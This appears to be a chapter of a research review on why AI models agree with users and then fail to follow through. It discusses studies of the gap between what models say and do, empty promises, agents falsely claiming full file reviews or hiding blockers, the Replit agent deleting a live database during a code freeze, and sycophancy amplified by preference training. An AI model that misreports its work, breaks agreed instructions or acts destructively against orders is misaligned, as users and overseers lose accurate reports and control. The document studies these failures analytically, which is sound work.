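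Language models don't have a general bias towards yes, but many tend to favour the person they are talking to, by an amount that varies with the model, the wording and the product.

All of these researchers scored only what the models wrote. A model that calls a user's plan excellent doesn't then have to carry it out. When Shin's auditor tells an assistant to open each file individually, the assistant's "yes" is similarly agreeable, but the auditor also needs the assistant to open them.

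## Do models follow instructions they have agreed to follow?

The say-do gap is how often a model says it will follow an instruction minus how often it does. If an assistant agrees in all ten sessions to open files one at a time but opens them that way in only seven, the gap is 100% − 70%, or 30 percentage points.

The gap is a difference between two totals, so it can miss broken agreements. Suppose an assistant agrees to an instruction in five sessions but ignores it, then objects in five others but follows it. It agreed half the time and complied half the time, so its gap is zero, although it broke every agreement. Models do sometimes object to a request and still act on it. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests and found that a refusal or ethical objection accompanied a harmful tool call in 8.57% of the cases with a substantive call.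 The gap is easier to interpret when a model agrees every time, because it then equals the share of agreements the model broke.

### Fifty files

Shin tested six models, all released in 2025 or earlier. In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check and could read them one at a time or hand them to a batch tool. Each model did the task ten times under each of four framings. The table shows the average percentage of files each model read individually.

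| Model | "Check these files" (default) | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

Under the default framing, no model read any files individually in any of its ten sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times, so the gap between its rates of agreeing and complying was 100 percentage points. The six models together agreed at least 90% of the time.

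Shin also tried four other procedures. The models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, as in an audit trail, 63% when they had to report on each file before opening the next, and 20% when they had to read three sources individually before comparing them. They complied 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal information before analysing the documents. They had no batch tool for this privacy task, so a shortcut offered by a tool can't be why they skipped the masking.

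According to Shin, people who rate replies can see and reward a written reason, but can't see whether the assistant masked the names before it started its analysis. That could explain the 97% and the 4%, but not why Claude Sonnet 4 followed the three-source procedure in every session while Gemini, Llama and Mistral never did, since Shin says developers trained all of them on human preferences.

Two changes greatly improved compliance on the file task. One was removing the batch tool, which Shin tested on three models. Average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reaching 100% and Llama only 24%. But without the batch tool, even a model that ignored the instruction would probably have read the files one at a time, because it had no easier way to check them. The result shows that the models used the shortcut when they had it, but it doesn't show that they would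 follow the instruction when they had a choice.

In the other experiment, Shin corrected the models once, partway through each session, and they then complied in all 30 sessions. But when Shin further trained two smaller models on examples of good behaviour, they learned to pick the right tool 67% of the time and never completed the whole job as instructed.

Shin surveyed about 75 benchmarks and found none that measured whether a model had followed the user's method. *OctoBench* (2026) came out a few months earlier and tests whether coding agents silently break rules while getting the right result, so Shin was probably not the first to look beyond results.

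### What the default sessions asked for

The 0% figure means little unless the models in the default sessions were told to read the files one at a time. Shin quotes the default framing as "check these files", which doesn't specify a method. If that was the whole request, a model that used the batch tool did nothing wrong. The paper and its appendices don't include the full prompts, but Shin has released the task suite, so other researchers could check.

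The agreement rates suggest that the models did have the instruction, since Claude Sonnet 4 could hardly have agreed ten times to a procedure that nobody had mentioned. The "deadline tomorrow" results suggest the same, because three models read every file individually even though a deadline is a reason to work faster. "Check these files" may have been only the start of a longer request.

Other results fit the opposite reading. A single correction should work every time if it was the first clear statement of what the user wanted. In another experiment, Shin varied where the instruction appeared. Models complied 26% of the time when it appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when Shin repeated it. So models that certainly had the instruction often followed it.

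Shin's replications don't settle this. Compliance was again 0% in 45 sessions that varied how random the models' output was, and in 45 default sessions on medical, legal and educational material. But if the original request left out the instruction, these sessions may have too.

The explicit ban on batch reading is better evidence because its wording leaves little doubt about what was asked. Four of the six models then read at least 90% of the files individually. Llama read 10% that way and GPT-4o read none. Shin doesn't report how often GPT-4o agreed to the ban, however, so it may not have broken an agreement.

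The safest conclusion is that most of these models followed a blunt instruction, but some ignored even that. The claim that all six promised to follow a procedure and never did depends on prompts that the paper doesn't show.

### Is the gap inevitable?

Shin also offers a mathematical argument that the gap is bound to appear. The raters' reward depends only on what an assistant writes, while the user's benefit depends on what it does. Shin shows that for any assistant that earns the highest possible reward, if its actions can vary while its words stay the same, another assistant could earn the same reward and be more useful.

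For example, two assistants both reply, "Yes, I will read each file individually." One does, and the other uses the batch tool. Raters who see only the reply score them equally, so training on those scores doesn't encourage the second assistant to read the files individually.

But training doesn't make the first assistant more like the second, either. The argument shows that a better, equally rewarded assistant exists, but not that training produces the worse one. To conclude that the average gap is positive, Shin adds that training pushes agreement towards 100% and that models then do the work in whatever way takes the least effort. Both claims are plausible, but they are about how training turns out, so they need experimental evidence.

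The argument also doesn't apply when developers reward what a model does. If they score the action log as well as the reply, the two assistants no longer earn the same reward.

### Can a reader detect it?

According to a second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. The theorem concerns the part of an assistant's behaviour that its text doesn't predict, so it is true almost by definition.

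The proof also assumes that this unpredictable part follows the same pattern whatever the assistant writes. Suppose that 80% of replies quoting a detail from every file come from compliant sessions, but only 20% of other replies do. A reader who knew this could judge 80% of sessions correctly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its assumption fails here. If each session counts as either compliant or not, and no reply makes it certain which, the assumption holds only when every reply is equally likely to come from a compliant session. The proof then assumes its own conclusion, that the text doesn't help a reader judge compliance.

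Shin tested whether people could tell genuine, partial and false compliance apart by asking nine volunteers to classify 29 sessions from the text alone. The volunteers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions.

A score of zero is strange, because people guessing at random among three categories should have got about five right. The volunteers seem to have tended to be suspicious whatever they read, and someone who calls every session false will miss all the compliant ones. The volunteers' score on the other 14 sessions would show whether they could tell the two kinds apart.

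Six AI models judged the same 29 sessions from the text. They got 40% to 53% right on average, and 60% at best. Random guessing would get about 33%, so the text may contain some useful clues. But the evidence for this is weak, because calling every session compliant would get 52%, and the best score beats that by only two or three sessions. A reader could judge compliance far more accurately from the action log.

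### Committing to a rule, then choosing

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* found much smaller gaps between what three newer models said they would do and what they chose. The researchers first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then described a situation at work and offered several options, sometimes adding urgency, a manager's demand or an argument that the rule didn't apply, and finally challenged the model's choice. Another model scored the strength of the commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice followed the rule.

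Every commitment scored 4 or 5. GLM-5.3-Flash then broke the rule in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and Gemma 4 31B in 2.9%.

The conditions favoured the models, because the researchers had told them they were "compliance-aware" assistants and given them invented memories of resisting pressure. Without this material, Gemma broke the rule in 8.8% of runs, while the results for the other two models hardly changed.

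The more important difference from Shin's experiments is that the models only had to answer a multiple-choice question. The compliant answer took no more work than any other, and the models never had to carry it out. The study therefore tests whether a general statement of intent matches a later, more specific one, not whether the models would act on either.

Some of the failures may also have been mistakes. A model that misread a rule could choose a forbidden option while trying to comply, and the researchers would count this as a broken commitment.

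### Promises in games

The rates are far higher in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where nine models broke an average of 56.6% of their public promises about moves in six simple games. In one game, each of three players starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. Each token a player contributes therefore returns only 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 tokens to that player, so a player ends up with the most tokens by keeping all five, whatever the others do.

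The researchers made these promises on the models' behalf. They told each model that it had publicly announced a certain move, and worked through the possible announcements. They also told it that its goal was to maximise its own payout. A model that pursued this goal perfectly would contribute nothing every time, so it would break any promise to give one to five tokens and keep only a promise to give none. If the six promises came up equally often, it would break five in six, or 83%.

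GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models all broke 83% of their promises in the three-player version, while the smaller Qwen model broke none. The models that broke promises seem to have followed the instruction to maximise their payout instead of keeping a promise that somebody else had written.

Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. They also had another model read the explanations given for more than 20,000 broken promises, and found that most barely acknowledged the break or didn't mention it. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have left out the promise simply because it was explaining its move.

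In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models make their own announcements. The models played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose a move. When all five players were the same model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game.

The 0% comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so everyone benefits from knowing what the others will do. But it broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where one player has to take a loss to spare the whole group a bigger one. In a third game, about splitting a restaurant bill, it broke all of them in the first round and 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

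In the groups that broke the most announcements, the models' private written plans had already described the break more than 90% of the time. Judging by these plans, the models were bluffing rather than failing to do what they intended. Nothing comparable is known about Shin's file readers, which had no opponents to mislead.

A broken announcement isn't always selfish. In the restaurant game, where players split the bill, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements, mostly by announcing an expensive dish and ordering a cheap one. Everyone did better than if they had all ordered the expensive dish.

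### A code freeze

The best-known case outside the laboratory involves a coding agent made by Replit. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Lemkin posted its messages on social media, including one in which it wrote that it had ignored his instruction to do nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would keep the database used for development separate from the live one.

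The agent was clearly told about the freeze and clearly broke it, but it is less clear that it had agreed to it beforehand. Its later explanation that it had panicked is more text from the same model and is poor evidence of what went wrong. Like Shin's removal of the batch tool, Masad's remedy doesn't depend on the agent keeping a promise, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it.

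### Why the rates differ

The same model can be very reliable in one of these tests and unreliable in another. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The standing instructions told the assistant to care about cost and mentioned an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Across variations in wording and fines, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

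Gemma 4 31B, one of these models, kept to the rule 97% of the time in the multiple-choice study. As a purchasing assistant, it chose a certified supplier every time when the instructions said that the state "requires" one and mentioned no fine. When the instructions added that a fine of $2,400 was possible but unlikely, compliance fell to 48%. It fell to 32% when they said only that the state had a regulation "covering purchases over $1k", without explaining what it required.

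The models in this experiment hadn't first agreed to the rule, so the results don't measure a say-do gap. They do show how much a model's behavior depends on the situation. Vague wording leaves room for the model to do something other than follow the rule, which may also have happened in Shin's default sessions. A competing goal, such as saving money or winning a game, gives it a reason to break the rule. In the multiple-choice study, by contrast, the models had explicit rules and instructions to put those rules first.

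Few of the purchasing failures happened because the models forgot the rule. The models broke it more than 6,000 times, and in 96% of those cases they mentioned it in their stated reasoning. They usually cited the rule and then gave a reason for buying from someone else.

Newer models may do better on Shin's task, but the purchasing results give no simple way to predict which ones. Several of the developers say they trained their models on agent tasks, where the reward can depend on what a model does as well as what it writes. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither these descriptions nor benchmark scores predicted compliance. The developers may have rewarded models for finishing a task without checking whether they followed the user's method, in which case a batch call that produced a good summary would still have earned the full reward.

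An auditor therefore can't take a failure rate from one of these studies and apply it to another job. A 3-point gap on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of whether the same assistant will open fifty files one at a time when a batch tool is available. To find out, the auditor would have to give the assistant the files, the tool and the exact instruction, and count the files it opened.

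## Do models promise or report work that never happens?

Shin's models could have opened the files one at a time, but a model can also promise something it has no way to do. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to remind her to pay the rent tomorrow, and it replies, "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am." If the chatbot has no scheduler, it won't run again until she next writes to it, so she will get no reminder. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or running conditions can carry out.

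The chatbot might instead reply, "Done! Reminder set for 9 am." It has then reported work that never happened. Either way, she goes to bed believing she will get a reminder.

Shin had to compare each promise with what the model did next. But anyone who knows which tools the chatbot has can recognize an empty commitment immediately, because the chatbot has no way to fulfill it.

### How a promise can be empty

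Tang and colleagues describe three types of failure. In a capability failure, the agent lacks the means to do what it promises. For example, it promises to email a summary when it has no email tool, or to remember an allergy when it has no memory between conversations. In a temporal failure, such as the rent reminder, the action is due when the agent won't be running. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that someone else will act ("A colleague will call you back") but has no way to ask them.

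"Once you send the file, I'll review it" is not empty, because the agent will run again when the file arrives.

If an agent has a scheduler but writes "I'll remind you at 9 am" without using it, it could have kept the promise, but the reminder won't come. Tang and colleagues call this an unanchored promise. They count a reply as a failure if it contains an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim that something is already done.

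### Asking small models for reminders

They wrote or adapted 293 requests that invite a promise of later action. In 93, the user wants a reminder or follow-up. The rest are requests to watch for an event, arrange for a person to get in touch, deliver something later, or remember something for the next conversation, with 50 of each.

The models received these requests in five set-ups. In the first they had no tools, and in the second they had a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets an agent act later. Each of the other three kept those tools and added either a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass requests to human staff. The researchers ran every set-up with and without a short statement of what the agent could do after its reply. They also told the models to act either as a general assistant or as a customer support agent. The figures below are for the general assistant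 unless otherwise noted.

When four small, publicly downloadable models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) had no tools and were not told their limits, they made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done something in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The failure rate for individual models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. In another 41.2% of replies, the models openly declined or told the user how to get the result another way, so they can turn down such requests but don't do so reliably.

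OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and never falsely claimed to have done something. But it also scored every reply, including its own, and the human annotators who checked the scoring looked only at the small models' replies. It was too strict on those, as the annotators agreed with 69% of the failures it marked. Tang and colleagues calculate that the small models' true failure rate was still at least 31.5%. To have failed that often, GPT-6.1 Sol would have had to miss about six in seven of its own failures, so much of the difference is probably real.

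The failure rate also depends on what users ask for. With no tools, and with both roles combined, the small models failed on 82% of requests to remember something but only 19% of requests to watch for an event. They failed on 52% of the requests that the researchers wrote from templates, compared with 26% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands. The researchers found no suitable requests in two large collections of chatbot conversations, because people seldom asked those chatbots to do anything later. In one of the collections, from 2023 and 2024, they estimate that chatbots without tools made about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies. The 45.9% figure therefore applies to requests for later action, not to chatbot replies in general.

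Giving the models a support role reduced the failure rate to 30.6%, but in that role 27.3% of their promises were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant.

### Promising regardless of the tools

Empty commitments resemble gratuitous concurrence quite closely, because the model often agrees whether or not it can do what the user asks.

A model's tools make some difference to whether it accepts a request. The small models accepted about 46% of requests when they could carry out none of them. With a scheduler they accepted about 70%, backing 54.8% of requests with a call to the scheduler and failing on another 14.8%. Suppose a user thinks her assistant is equally likely to have a scheduler or no tools. If it accepts her request, her estimate that it has a scheduler should rise from 50% to about 60%. This is weak evidence, but stronger than the young man's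 yes in the police station, which moved the officer's estimate only to 51%.

A readiness to agree can also be useful. Llama failed in half of its replies when it had no tools, but it used a scheduler for 77% of requests when it had one. Qwen was more careful without tools, but with a scheduler it declined 15% of the requests it could properly have carried out. A fix that only makes models refuse more often will increase this over-refusal.

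### Three fixes

Tang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the failures. The simplest was to state the facts to the model, for example "You run only when the user sends a message." The second was to give the model a card of instructions to use the right tool immediately and never promise a later action without using it. The third was to check each finished reply and ask the model to rewrite it if the checker found a failure.

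| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Instruction card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Stating the facts nearly halved the failures when the models had no tools, but made no overall difference when they had a scheduler. With the scheduler, and both roles combined, failures fell from 62% to 50% on requests to remember something, which a scheduler can't do, but rose from 6% to 9% on requests to watch for an event, which it can handle. Knowing its limits may stop a model from promising what it can't do, but it doesn't make the model use the scheduler.

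The card told the models to use the tool, but when they had a scheduler, it mainly made them refuse more often. They declined about 16% of the requests they could have carried out, up from 7%.

Checking and rewriting did best in the table, but the comparison favours it because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and then scored the results. If the checker wrongly flagged an honest reply and then accepted the rewritten version, that counted as an improvement. The checker also relies on GPT-6.1 Sol, whose own failure rate was about 4% with no tools and 3% with a scheduler. A company that can afford to run that model on every reply could consider letting it answer the user directly.

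Rewriting also never adds a missing tool call. If the assistant has a scheduler but didn't use it, the woman with the rent to pay learns from the rewritten reply that she has no reminder. That is much better than believing she has one, but she still has to set it herself.

### Claiming to have read every file

An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own action log shows it did not do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaims with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. They gave twelve models five review tasks: a security audit and an infrastructure review of 100 files each, a decision on whether to release a 221-file payments program, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from 519 documents. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, mostly running in their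 companies' own coding software. Each model did each task 20 times, but Gemini refused the three involving code.

The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools had shown the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. A single such line in search results was enough, but the file's name alone was not. This standard is very lenient, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the text.

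Even so, the agents failed to touch every file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs. In the most extreme example they print, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

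The figure for explicit claims is more reliable than the total, because the tasks asked for a one-page brief and a sensible reviewer might search for likely problems without reading everything. But the prompts also asked the agents to say how they had scoped their reviews, so a user could reasonably expect them to mention a large gap. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model.

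Misleading reports took different forms across models. Grok-4.6's reports explicitly claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but 65.9% didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5's reports always included a statement about coverage, and in 59% of its incomplete runs that statement was a false claim to have read everything.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so an agent asked to review five files may well read and report on all of them correctly. Every collection was small enough for the proprietary models to handle at once, so length limits don't explain why those models skipped files.

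### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

False claims don't themselves cause agents to miss defects. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot. The most important factor was whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when they had read those lines, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim is harmful because it takes away the user's reason to check the remaining files.

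In another experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the use of subagents, which are additional agents that do part of the work. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The incomplete reviews were misleading more often (93.8% compared with 80.7%), but misleading reviews still fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30% because so many more reviews were complete.

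When an agent passes on a subagent's false report, its own context may contain no record that contradicts the report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (a document about the model's testing and risks), that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Some agents made false claims about files they had opened. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model described the faulty step as though it were correct and wrote that every step had a justification, although that one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking what was on the page. If so, its mistake is closer to that of Ms C, the dialysis patient who sincerely believed she had understood her blood results,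 than to agreeing for the sake of it.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Two studies examined what agents tell software developers during ordinary work. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share, so their findings are not independent evidence about how common the problem is.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). They don't present this as the rate for the whole collection, because they took one report per session and could use only sessions with adequate records.

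To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. These admissions are weak evidence on their own, because a model that tends to agree with users might admit to a mistake it hadn't made. The researchers therefore checked each claim against the records, and excluded another 56 that the records couldn't settle.

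Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69.3% of cases. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt. These agents had done real work, which made their reports more convincing.

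After a challenge, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases ran much longer.

A checker with access to the log can catch most of these claims. Yang and colleagues built one with GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. Shin's judges, who had only the text, did little better than chance.

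### Plans, logs and reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what agents said they would do, what they did and what they said afterwards. On average, reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Leaving out most actions isn't a fault in itself, since few developers would want to read a list of all 59, but someone who reads only the report can't reconstruct much of the work.

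The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. To measure this, the researchers reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, editing and running commands. They calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted how much appeared in the same order in the log. This difference had a correlation of 0.55 with the share of the plan that the agent had not carried out in order.

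Part of this correlation is built into the method. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The report can therefore resemble the plan more than the log only if the agent departed from the plan. Still, where agents departed furthest, this was true of the typical report. It may have an innocent explanation, since a plan and a report are both short descriptions of the same job, written by the same model.

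Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim. A person who checked 99 of its verdicts disagreed with 44, and in 37 of those the model had wrongly judged the claim to be supported. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The individual examples are still informative. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, and another said it had submitted a set of changes for review when the log contained no such step.

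### Leaving out the obstacle

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of related behaviour, such as deception in coding and how the model behaves when its search tool is broken.

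Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news headline that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures" and points out that the headline omits what Astra is being compared with. A doubling could also mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, which would matter very differently to a user. And "hide" suggests an intention, which an omission alone doesn't show. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can often mention the obstacle when told to.

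### Expected answers and false reports

Empty promises resemble gratuitous concurrence more than most false reports do. The young man in the police station may not have understood the question, and a chatbot that promises to do something tomorrow may have no information about whether it will be running then. But when Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs, its context contained a record that it had opened only one, and nobody had asked it a leading question.

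Some overclaims resemble the answer of the woman in Darwin who told her physician that she drank two or three cups a day because she knew that was the right amount. A user who asks an agent to review 240 proofs, and wants to know how it scoped the review, plainly hopes to hear that it read them all. Other errors are simply false reports that please nobody. For example, one agent in Yang's collection added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of 14.

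A researcher could test how much the expected answer matters by giving agents the same files and changing only the final question. Half would say whether they had read every file, and the other half would list the files they hadn't opened. If agents overclaim mainly because a full review is the expected answer, the second group should overclaim much less. If instead they have lost track of what they read, their lists should be wrong too.

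## Which human causes carry over to models?

A human cause of yes-saying carries over to models if they have something similar, changing it changes their behavior, and nothing else explains that change better. Researchers can test this more thoroughly on models than on people because they can run the same model thousands of times, compare copies from different stages of training, or alter the model's internal activity while it generates an answer.

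### Training on what people like

People often say yes to keep a conversation pleasant. The closest equivalent in a model is its training on human preferences. If people like agreement, this training should teach the model to agree.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which replies people will prefer. They then train the assistant to score well with the reward model without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of this process, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the reply's reward, and β is how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the earlier behaviour.

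Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the model's replies agree with it before training. If A is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing replies and C is its average over the correcting ones, the share that agree after training is

pA ÷ (pA + (1 − p)C)

Agreement therefore rises whenever A is larger than C. If A is twice C and 30% of replies agreed at first, the share rises to about 46%. If only 1% agreed at first, the same ratio raises the share to about 2%, because there are so few agreeing replies for training to favour. In Gudjonsson and Clark's model of suggestibility, a clear memory protects a witness in much the same way.

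Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong opinion to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had an assistant write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

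The last result follows partly from the method, since keeping the highest-scoring reply selects for whatever scores well. But the researchers had sorted the questions using replies from a different model, so the reward models' preferences at least carried over from one model's writing to another's. The reward models also favoured the correction on most questions, so preference training can lead a model towards either agreement or correction.

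The human preferences used to train reward models seem to favour agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between replies. In two of them, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In the third, the difference was 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, and it is useful for a model to learn to agree with correct claims.

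One exception was Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages. When a user made an unsound claim about morals or a personal relationship, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. It was 3.4 points in a collection where crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves, and −2.3 points in the third collection. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, although the collections differ in many other ways.

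Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much a slight preference grows in training. But for each of 20 values, such as empathy, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge model instructed to favour the value, and another copy with a judge instructed to favour its opposite. For "social harmony", the judge was instructed to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

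The copies whose judges favoured the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the others. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which is good evidence that a judge's instructions can cause agreement. But the researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect. When 20 values were chosen at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. A copy trained with a neutral judge still agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of replies, so most of this agreement came from something else.

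### Imitating conversation

Models may pick up empty agreement from the text they learn from before preference training. People in conversation usually cooperate, so a model that predicts what comes next may produce "Yes, of course" after a request because a person would. If so, empty agreement should appear in models that have had no preference training.

In at least one unusual test, a model said yes regardless of the facts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) told models that a researcher might have inserted a thought into their internal activity, and asked whether they detected one. The version of Google's Gemma 3 27B that had learned only to predict text said yes in 42.3% of trials where nothing had been inserted. It said yes about as often when a thought had been inserted, so its answer didn't indicate whether one was there. The fully trained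 version never said yes when nothing had been inserted.

Macar and colleagues tested published copies of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training. False yeses remained common after training on example answers and fell to about zero only after preference training. This is some evidence against the view that preference training makes models say yes.

However, the trained model also missed most of the inserted thoughts. When the researchers disabled the internal pattern that drives Gemma's refusals, its correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false detections from 0% to 7.3%. Training may have taught it to deny having thoughts, whether or not the denial was right. Preference training seems to favour whichever answer earns the reward, which may mean agreeing with a user's theory but answering "no" when asked about a machine's inner life. A question about inserted thoughts is very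 different from a request for a reminder. A better test would give reminder requests to the copies of OLMo from each stage and compare how many empty promises they make.

### Who is asking

Eades argues that people say yes partly because the questioner has power over them. In Shin's file-reading experiment, authority seems to have made models more reliable. The phrase "as a senior auditor" raised the share of files they read individually from 0% to an average of about 61%.

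Shin's result conflicts less with the human evidence than it appears to. Power affects what people do as well as what they say, and a driver who says yes to a police search usually opens the boot. A suspect's yes to "You were at the shop, weren't you?" is unreliable because pressure can change his answer without changing where he was. Shin measured what the models did, and the models already agreed at least 90% of the time under the default framing, so authority had little room to raise their agreement.

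It's also unclear whether authority caused the increase. The phrase might describe the user or assign a role to the model, and either way it suggests careful work. Mentioning a deadline raised the average even more, to about 75%, although a deadline gives nobody any power. Perhaps any sign that the job mattered would have raised it.

Models respond more clearly to signs of what a user wants to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages containing doubtful claims, some preceded by a paragraph describing the supposed writer. The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Describing someone other than the writer made little difference.

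Without any description, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. This resembles the effect of an officer who frowns when someone answers no. But the grader considered the writer's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

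### Not being told its situation

A suspect may say yes because he hasn't understood the question. A chatbot that promises a reminder may process the request correctly but lack information about whether it will run again after the conversation. Tang and colleagues point out that companies give a model a list of its tools but almost never include this information. They cite the philosopher John Searle's idea that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what they promise.

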